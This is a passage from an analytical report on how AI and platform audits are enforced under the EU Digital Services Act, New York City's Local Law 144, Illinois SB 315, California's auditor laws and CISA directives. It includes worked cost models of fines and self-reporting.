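Real fixes therefore seem likely to account for a good part of the improvement, but exactly how much is uncertain. KPMG's method adds some noise. Wikipedia's auditor gave one opinion for each article of the Act, and KPMG applied it to every obligation in the article, so a single negative opinion could count several times. KPMG also conducts these audits, including TikTok's, and has an interest in showing that they work. Its figures come from public reports, so other researchers could recount them.

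### What the Commission found for itself

The Commission became much more active in 2026. It fined the Chinese marketplace Temu €200 million in May and AliExpress €550 million in July, the largest fine so far, as Jahangir reports in *EU Turns to Online Marketplaces After Record AliExpress Fine* (2026). By early December it had made 20 preliminary findings of breaches under the Act but had fined only three companies, according to inSüdthüringen's *Soziale Medien*. Critics call this too hesitant, but the Commission answers that its decisions must hold up in court and that it would rather improve services than impose fines.

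The AliExpress case shows what direct testing can add to an audit. In the first round of audits, KPMG withheld its opinion on the company's systemic risk duties. The Brussels Times' *EU fines AliExpress €550m as moderation failures leave users at risk* reports that the Commission's own tests found many illegal products that AliExpress had recommended or advertised to shoppers before it effectively removed them. AliExpress had also relied on a single indicator that didn't properly measure how well its moderation worked. AliExpress calls the fine disproportionate and says it has invested heavily in compliance.

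In the first round of audits, EY gave no opinion on several of Facebook's duties concerning reports of illegal content and appeals, because the Commission was investigating. In November 2026 Meta agreed to let Facebook and Instagram users report such content in two clicks. It had previously taken 11 to 20, according to TechCentral.ie's *Meta bows to EU pressure, pledges two-click reporting of illegal content*. The Commission might well have had confidential evidence about Facebook, but an auditor could have counted the clicks without it.

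Holznagel found little sign that first-round auditors had tested the platforms in this way. In *Beyond the Checkbox*, Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues (2026) examined the first audits of YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok and also found inconsistent methods and little technical depth. They recommend software that poses as users and records how the algorithms respond. Earlier research they cite found that TikTok explained 34 percent of the videos it showed to some test accounts by saying that the user had commented on similar ones, although those accounts had never commented on anything. An auditor who checked only that TikTok provides explanations would have missed these false explanations.

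### The third round

Companies began publishing their third set of reports in late 2026, and some were still missing on 1 December. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) found that many auditors had again declined to judge matters under investigation. KPMG gave no opinion on how TikTok protects minors or lets users report illegal content. Deloitte left seven areas out of its audit of the fashion marketplace Shein. As the Commission opens more cases, this practice leaves more of the audit without an opinion.

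FTI was again more willing to criticise. It found that the pornography site Pornhub had failed to protect minors for the second year in a row. Pornhub had refused to check every visitor's age, arguing that this would push people towards less safe sites and endanger adults' privacy. FTI rejected that argument. AliExpress had rated the risk of fraud on its site "very low", and FTI faulted it for not showing that its safeguards worked. AliExpress had dropped its first auditor, KPMG, so companies that change auditors don't always get a more lenient one.

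The third round also includes X's account of the risks from AI images. In late 2025 and early 2026, people used X's chatbot, Grok, to alter photographs of real people, including children. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, puts the number of resulting child sexual abuse images at 23,000 or more. In its 2026 risk assessment, X acknowledges that AI makes intimate fakes cheaper to produce, but Scott and Jahangir note that it mostly treats them as content made elsewhere. BDO had given no opinion on X's previous risk assessment, a few months before the scandal. An opinion would have been an independent check on X's assessment, though it might not have prevented the abuse, since BDO might have missed the danger too.

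Year-to-year comparisons are also becoming harder. Meta merged its risk assessments for Facebook and Instagram and cut their combined length by 45 percent, and several companies changed how they score risks. Scott and Jahangir describe a public library of the reports, built by their publication, Tech Policy Press, which people can search with an AI assistant. The library makes long documents easier to use, but it can't help where an auditor gave no opinion.

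### Public reasons and cautious auditors

The strongest argument for the implement-or-explain duty is that it reveals information companies would otherwise keep private. Outsiders can judge X's reasons for rejecting FTI's advice because X had to publish them. They can also compare Pornhub's case against age checks with its auditor's reply. Facebook's first audit revealed that the platform counts a user as "frequently" posting manifestly illegal content only after seven violations in a year, and then blocks the user's access for 24 hours in the region concerned. Holznagel considers this policy surprisingly lenient.

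A public record can also help a regulator. On 3 December 2026 the Commission preliminarily found that Meta had failed to deal with scam advertisements. Xinhua's *EU says Meta breaches Digital Services Act* (2026) reports that the risk had appeared, largely unchanged, in Meta's first four yearly risk assessments. Those were Meta's own assessments, not audits, but a regulator could use published answers to an auditor in the same way. If a company promised the same fix three years in a row, the regulator could more easily argue that it wasn't taking the problem seriously.

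The main argument against the duty is that it applies only to recommendations, and the company chooses and pays the auditor who makes them. A critical auditor creates work and embarrassment for the client, while a cautious one can withhold an opinion, recommend that the client "consider" a change, or accept the client's own definitions. EY's contract with Meta stated that EY would give no opinions on legal interpretation, so EY largely assessed Facebook against Facebook's own understanding of the law. Other auditors will have noticed that X left FTI soon after its audit, perhaps because of FTI's approach.

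Both arguments seem right, and they concern different parts of the process. Publication works well once an auditor has made a specific recommendation, but it gives auditors little reason to make one. Solarova and colleagues mention rotating audit firms and publicly funded auditors as possible remedies. Either would weaken the company's control over who audits it, though a rotated auditor could still follow the industry's advice on withholding opinions. The Commission could address that directly by telling auditors that an investigation does not justify leaving an obligation out of the audit.

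A smaller change would be to keep each recommendation open until an auditor has tested the fix or accepted the company's reasons, even if the company changes auditors. Under that rule, BDO would have had to report whether X had produced the missing assessment of its data risks.

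## Laws, deadlines and penalties that turn findings into obligations

A law can require an organisation to undergo an audit, publish the result, respond to the findings, fix the problems, and pay a penalty if it fails to do any of these. Lawmakers often impose only the first two requirements, so a company can comply fully with an audit law without fixing any of the problems the audit finds.

| Law | Be audited | Publish | Answer the findings | Fix the problems | Pay for failing |
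| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New York City's Local Law 144 | Yearly, for covered hiring tools | A summary of the results | No | No | Up to $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for each later one |
| Illinois SB 315 | Yearly from 2028, for large frontier developers | A summary and a redacted report | No | No duty to follow the auditor, but the developer must keep to its own safety framework | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million per violation |
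| California's AB 1405 and SB 813 | No | No | No | No | An auditor can lose its registration; the audited company pays nothing |
| EU Digital Services Act, Article 37 | Yearly, for the largest services | The audit and the company's reply | Yes | No duty to follow the auditor, but the service must obey the Act | Up to 6 percent of worldwide turnover |

The table covers only what each law adds. An employer whose hiring tool discriminates can still lose a lawsuit under ordinary discrimination law, whatever its auditor found.

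### New York City's Local Law 144

Since July 2023, employers that use an automated tool to screen people for jobs in New York City have needed a bias audit by an independent auditor every year. They must have the audit before using the tool, post a summary of the results, and notify candidates at least 10 business days in advance (Langley, 2026, *NYC Local Law 144*).

The auditor calculates how often the tool selects people of each sex, race and ethnicity, then divides each group's rate by the highest rate to get an "impact ratio". If a tool selects 50 percent of men and 30 percent of women, the ratio for women is 0.60, below the 0.80 threshold of the four-fifths rule. The employer can post that figure, keep using the tool and still comply with Local Law 144, because the law sets no minimum ratio. Lam and colleagues argue that an effective outside audit needs a definite outcome, such as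 a pass or a fail, so that other people can act on it, but the city requires only the numbers.

Employers also have a lot of control over whether the law covers them. It applies to tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) explains that, under the city's rules, a tool meets this test only if the employer relies on its output alone, weighs it more heavily than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a human judgement. An employer that gives the tool's score the same weight as an interview is probably outside the law.

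This makes it hard to tell how many employers are breaking the law. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 students look for the required documents from 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 employers (5 percent) and notices to candidates from 13 (3 percent). Some of the rest were presumably ignoring the law, but others may have used no such tool or decided that it didn't cover theirs. An outsider can't distinguish these cases, a situation the researchers call "null compliance".

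Of the audits found, nearly all reported impact ratios above 0.8. The tools may be mostly fair, or employers with bad results may have chosen not to post them, since they risk a small fine for a missing audit but a lawsuit if they publish a ratio of 0.60.

Missing data can also inflate the ratios. If a tool selects 200 of 400 men and 168 of 400 women, the ratio is 0.84. But suppose the auditor left out another 200 applicants who didn't state their sex, and the tool selected 40 of them. If all 200 were women, the true rate for women would be 208 out of 600, and the ratio would fall to 0.69. This is an extreme case, but the published ratio doesn't rule it out.

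### The Comptroller's review of the city

The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined the city's enforcement of the law from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective". The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, mostly waited for complaints. That works poorly here because applicants who never received a notice may not know that software screened them. Complaining was also difficult. DLA Piper reports that 75 percent of the auditors' test calls to the city's 311 helpline were misrouted and never reached the department.

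The department had also reviewed 32 published bias audits and identified one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 and identified at least 17 potential violations. The department might have successfully disputed some of them, but the gap is too large for that to be the whole explanation. According to the Comptroller, the department judged possible violations without using its formal enforcement workbook or consulting the city's technology office, though it could have done both. The regulator was careless in the same way as an auditor who approves an audit tool's findings without checking them.

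Timko and Schmidt add in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the department's documentation was incomplete. The department agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations. It promised to route complaints properly, train its staff, write down its procedures, and interview employers or ask for demonstrations of their tools where appropriate. These changes would be improvements, particularly the demonstrations, because a posted summary can't show how heavily an employer relies on the score.

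They are also promises made in response to an audit, and the Comptroller, like GAO, can only make recommendations. In August 2026, Cunningham and Witt (2026) still listed the review among the main current developments in employment AI law. So far, there is no clear sign that the city has changed the law itself or that employers are paying more fines.

### Illinois: a compulsory audit of the developer's own promises

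The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) covers "large frontier developers", meaning companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. From 1 January 2028, each must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and hire an independent auditor every year to check its compliance. The law firm Latham & Watkins (2026) notes that neither California nor New York has an equivalent audit duty.

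The auditor needs access to everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted documents. The company pays, but it can't make the fee depend on the result, and neither party may have a financial interest in the other. The auditor's report has to contain:

- whether the developer has substantially complied;
- any material deviations, with an explanation and any recommendations;
- a detailed assessment of internal controls, including whether the senior people in charge have real authority;
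- the methods used, the information reviewed and the people involved;
- the lead auditor's signature.

The developer has 30 days after receiving the report to post a summary and a redacted copy, and to send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General. The act does not prohibit auditors from using AI to read the documents, but a named person must certify the results, and an honest description of the methods should show how much of the reading the AI did.

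The act is weaker than the EU's implement-or-explain duty in that it doesn't require the developer to follow the recommendations or say why it won't. But it is stronger in that a developer that breaks its own framework can face a civil penalty whether or not an auditor recommended anything. An audit report that describes such a breach gives the Attorney General a good starting point for enforcement. A developer that falsely announces it has fixed the breach risks another penalty, because the act bans materially false statements about compliance with the framework, except reasonable statements made in good faith.

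Developers largely decide what to promise in their frameworks. The act lists ten subjects a framework must cover, such as the thresholds at which a model's abilities become dangerous and the safeguards that then apply, but it doesn't set the thresholds or choose the safeguards. If an auditor finds that a company has missed a demanding commitment, the company can meet it or publish a weaker one with a justification. The auditor can't prevent a company from weakening its commitment, but publication makes the change visible, which may deter some companies.

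Only the Attorney General can sue for these penalties, which are modest for companies like these. A developer with annual revenue of $500 million takes in about $9.6 million a week. If following its framework meant delaying a model by a month, the maximum fine for a first violation would be unlikely to persuade it to wait.

### California: rules for auditors and a choice for developers

California's two laws, both signed on 9 September 2026, regulate the auditors. From 2029, AB 1405 bans unregistered people and firms from selling or conducting a "covered AI audit". CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) gives the definition as an audit of the controls, processes or systems for an AI system that are necessary for compliance with state law.

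For each deficiency, the auditor's report must describe, "if appropriate", any technical, operational or governance measures that the auditor thinks would reasonably address it. The report must also disclose what the auditor didn't assess and any material gaps in the evidence. The auditor must keep the documents supporting the results for at least ten years. These rules would make it much easier to spot a report that someone signed without checking, which is what the anonymous writer alleged happened in the Delve case.

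The independence rules resemble GAO's. An auditor can't evaluate a system or control that it designed, built or operated for the client. An early version of the bill barred auditors from taking a job with the client for 12 months after the audit, but the final law bars individuals from seeking or accepting one only while they are working on the audit.

The report goes to the client, but neither law requires the client to publish it, respond to it or carry out the measures. If an auditor breaks the rules, the state can remove it from the registry after giving it a chance to correct the problem or contest the decision.

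SB 813 adds a voluntary upper tier of auditors, which the state will designate as "independent verification organizations" with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the law doesn't require any company to hire one or undergo an audit as a condition of developing or operating AI in California. Other statutes could still do so.

The incentive is supposed to come from the courts. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit took place under a standard identified by the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case. According to a legal commentary on Mondaq, courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor, though the exact meaning is unclear.

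Earlier drafts offered developers much more. A version recorded in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) would have made courts presume that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care, unless the injured person proved otherwise. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* (2025), which analyzed the bill as it stood that March, described this protection as civil immunity. Dropping it was probably wise, because a company that chooses and pays its certifier would have had a strong reason to look for a lenient one.

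The final wording could also work against a developer. If a developer shows a jury that it commissioned an audit, the injured person's lawyer will ask what the auditor recommended and whether the developer did it. An ignored recommendation about the fault that caused the injury would be damaging evidence. This risk gives developers a reason to act on an auditor's recommendations, or not to commission an audit.

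Some of this will happen sooner than the laws require. On 18 September, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered the state to publish the criteria for the upper tier by May 2027 and to open the auditor registry that year (Mondaq's commentary gives both May and December for the registry). The ban on unregistered audits still begins in 2029. Newsom also asked for recommendations by 16 November 2026 on placing verifiers inside frontier companies and having them check the companies' safety frameworks and risk assessments. This could eventually leave less up to the developers.

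### A binding deadline: software flaws in federal agencies

US cybersecurity rules turn some findings into a legal duty to fix them. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) keeps a list of software flaws that attackers are known to be exploiting. In 2021 it ordered civilian federal agencies to fix each listed flaw by a set date, normally within two weeks for new flaws. Federal law requires agencies to follow such orders, but CISA can't fine those that don't.

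CISA (2026) announced the current version, Binding Operational Directive 26-04, on 10 June. It updates the 2021 order and an older one about systems exposed to the internet, and directs agencies to fix high-risk flaws quickly and defer lower-risk ones. CyberScoop reports that the deadline depends on how many of four criteria a flaw meets. If it meets all four, the agency must fix it within three days and check whether attackers have already got in. According to Inside Privacy, agencies must write validation and enforcement procedures and clear responsibilities into their policies, so the directive also covers something like a closure check and a remediation owner.

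The order leaves agencies much less room to negotiate than an audit report does, since they can't reply that they will "consider" the repair. The White House's stop rule for high-impact AI is similar in form, but officials could avoid it by deciding that a use wasn't high-impact, whereas a flaw that CISA has listed by name is harder to relabel.

Agencies have 180 days, until 7 December 2026, to start meeting the new timelines, so there are no results yet. The most often quoted figures for the older order come from *A Global View of the CISA KEV Catalog* (2024), by the security ratings firm Bitsight. It found that organisations took a median of 174 days to fix listed flaws and 621 days to fix unlisted ones.

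Much of that 447-day difference must come from the danger the listed flaws pose, the publicity or the list's usefulness as a guide, rather than the deadline. CISA lists a flaw because attackers are using it and a remedy exists, and both are good reasons to hurry even without an order. The unlisted group includes many flaws that nobody has exploited and that a sensible security team would leave for later. Most of the organisations Bitsight observed were also outside the federal government, so the order didn't bind them.

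A fairer test compares how quickly bound and unbound organisations fix the same listed flaws. Bitsight found that federal agencies met CISA's deadlines more often than other organisations did. This is better evidence that the duty matters, though agencies also receive scanning and help from CISA that most companies don't. The new directive may allow a sharper comparison. If agencies fix flaws that meet all four criteria far faster than flaws that meet three, and unbound companies don't, the three-day deadline is probably the reason.

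Governance findings could have similar deadlines when the fix is equally definite. For example, a regulator could give the bank 60 days to run a missing bias test. A deadline for proper staff oversight of a chatbot would be much harder to set, because the bank could meet it by appointing a token reviewer. If a law attached a tight deadline to every flag from an audit tool, organizations would be legally required to act on false alarms and would waste money quickly.

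### When a fine is large enough

Economists have a simple way to think about penalties, which goes back to Gary Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1968). An organisation that cares only about cost will fix a problem when:

p × F + L > C

Here p is the chance of a penalty, F is its size, L is the other losses the fix is expected to prevent, such as lawsuits and lost customers, and C is the cost of the fix. Organisations also care about the law, their reputation and sometimes the people affected, so many will fix problems that fail this test. The formula is most useful for predicting what the least willing organisations will do.

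Consider an employer in New York City that has never had its hiring tool audited. Assume that an audit costs $20,000 and that L is zero. The fine is up to $500 for the first violation and $1,500 for each later one, and each day of use can count as a new violation. These are the maximum fines for a single violation a day:

| Days the city penalises | Fine (F) | Chance of a penalty (p) that makes the audit worth buying |
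| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | $500 | None: even a certain fine is cheaper than the audit |
| 30 | $44,000 | More than 45% |
| 365 | $546,500 | More than 3.7% |

The fines in Local Law 144 look trivial if the city penalises a single day of violation but serious if it penalises a whole year, so how many days the city penalises matters more here than what the law allows.

The value of p depends on how reliably the city notices violations. Suppose it reviews one employer in ten each year, notices one in 17 violations among those it reviews, as the Comptroller's figures might suggest, and always imposes the full year's fine when it notices one. Then p is about 0.6 percent and the expected fine is about $3,200, so the employer skips the audit. If reviewers noticed every violation, p would be 10 percent and the expected fine about $55,000, so the employer would buy the audit. The one-in-17 rate is a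 rough guide at best because it concerns faults in posted audits, and a missing audit should be easier to notice.

Now suppose the employer buys the audit, and it shows an impact ratio of 0.60 for women. Local Law 144 has no penalty for leaving the tool as it is, so F is zero and the decision to repair it depends on L. Assume a repair costs $150,000 and would remove the risk of a $2 million discrimination claim. If the chance of that claim is 2 percent, L is $40,000 and the employer does nothing. If posting the ratio raises the chance to 8 percent, L becomes $160,000 and the repair is worth making.

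This is the best case for a law that requires employers to publish audit results but not to fix the problems found. Such a law can work if somebody reads the results and can sue or complain, which is also why an employer might want to keep a bad result off its website.

### Whether penalties teach organisations not to look

Organisations can respond to penalties for bad findings by making fewer findings. An audit creates a record that a regulator or an injured person's lawyer may later use to show that the organisation knew about a problem. Alexander Pfaff and Chris Sanchirico analysed this in *Environmental Self-Auditing* (2000), which concerns companies that check their own compliance with pollution rules. They concluded that the conventional remedies were inadequate, and that fines should depend partly on how hard a company had tried to find its violations.

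AI tools make the problem more pressing. A bank that reads five of its 40 model files each year has a limited record of its failures. If a tool reads all 40, the bank may end up with dozens of documented problems it can't immediately fix. Its lawyers might reasonably advise it not to switch the tool on, or to set the threshold for a finding so high that the tool rarely reports one.

One of two common remedies is protected self-reporting, in which the regulator reduces or waives the fine for an organisation that finds a problem, reports it and fixes it promptly. The US Environmental Protection Agency has done this for decades. If a company discovers a violation through a systematic audit, reports it within 21 days and normally corrects it within 60, the agency waives the part of the fine that reflects the violation's seriousness. The agency can still recover what the company saved by breaking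 the rules, and the policy excludes repeat violations and those that cause serious harm.

A hypothetical example shows how much difference such protection makes. Suppose there is a 30 percent chance that an organisation has a serious problem. An audit costs $10,000 and a repair costs $100,000. If the organisation doesn't audit, the regulator has a 5 percent chance of catching any problem and fining the organisation $1 million. If it does audit, it repairs and reports any problem it finds, and without protection it also pays a $200,000 fine for the past violation.

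| Rules | Expected cost of not looking | Expected cost of looking, reporting and fixing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No protection for self-reports | $15,000 | $100,000 |
| No fine for prompt self-reports | $15,000 | $40,000 |
| No fine for prompt self-reports, and the regulator catches 15% of hidden problems | $45,000 | $40,000 |
| No fine for prompt self-reports, and skipping the audit costs $30,000 | $45,000 | $40,000 |

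With these numbers, protection makes an audit much cheaper but still not worthwhile, because the organisation has to pay for the repair. It will audit only if not doing so also becomes expensive, either because the regulator is more likely to find the problem itself or because skipping the audit carries its own penalty. Research on the EPA's programme fits this. In *Coerced Confessions* (2008), Jodi Short and Michael Toffel found that companies were more likely to report their own violations when regulators had recently been scrutinising them more closely.

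The other remedy is to fine an organisation only if it learns of a problem and then misses a deadline to fix it. This seems fair, and it removes the fear that an honest audit will immediately lead to a fine. On its own, though, it can reward waiting. If the organisation in the example knew it would always get a warning and time to make the repair, not looking for problems would cost it only $1,500 on average (a 30 percent chance of a problem, times a 5 percent chance of a warning, times the $100,000 repair).

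A penalty for inaction therefore works best when the audit is compulsory, so that the organisation can't avoid receiving notice. Local Law 144 and SB 315 both make audits compulsory, and neither penalises an organisation simply for receiving a bad finding. But neither sets a deadline for acting on one. A city or state could require the organisation to fix the problem behind each serious confirmed finding by a date agreed with the auditor, and fine it only if it missed that date without a good reason.

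Organisations could still influence what the auditor finds. A New York employer can argue that the law doesn't cover its tool, and a developer in Illinois can write a framework that is easy to comply with. Protecting honest findings reduces the temptation but doesn't remove it, because repairs still cost money. The regulator would also have to test some systems itself, including some whose owners say the law doesn't cover them.
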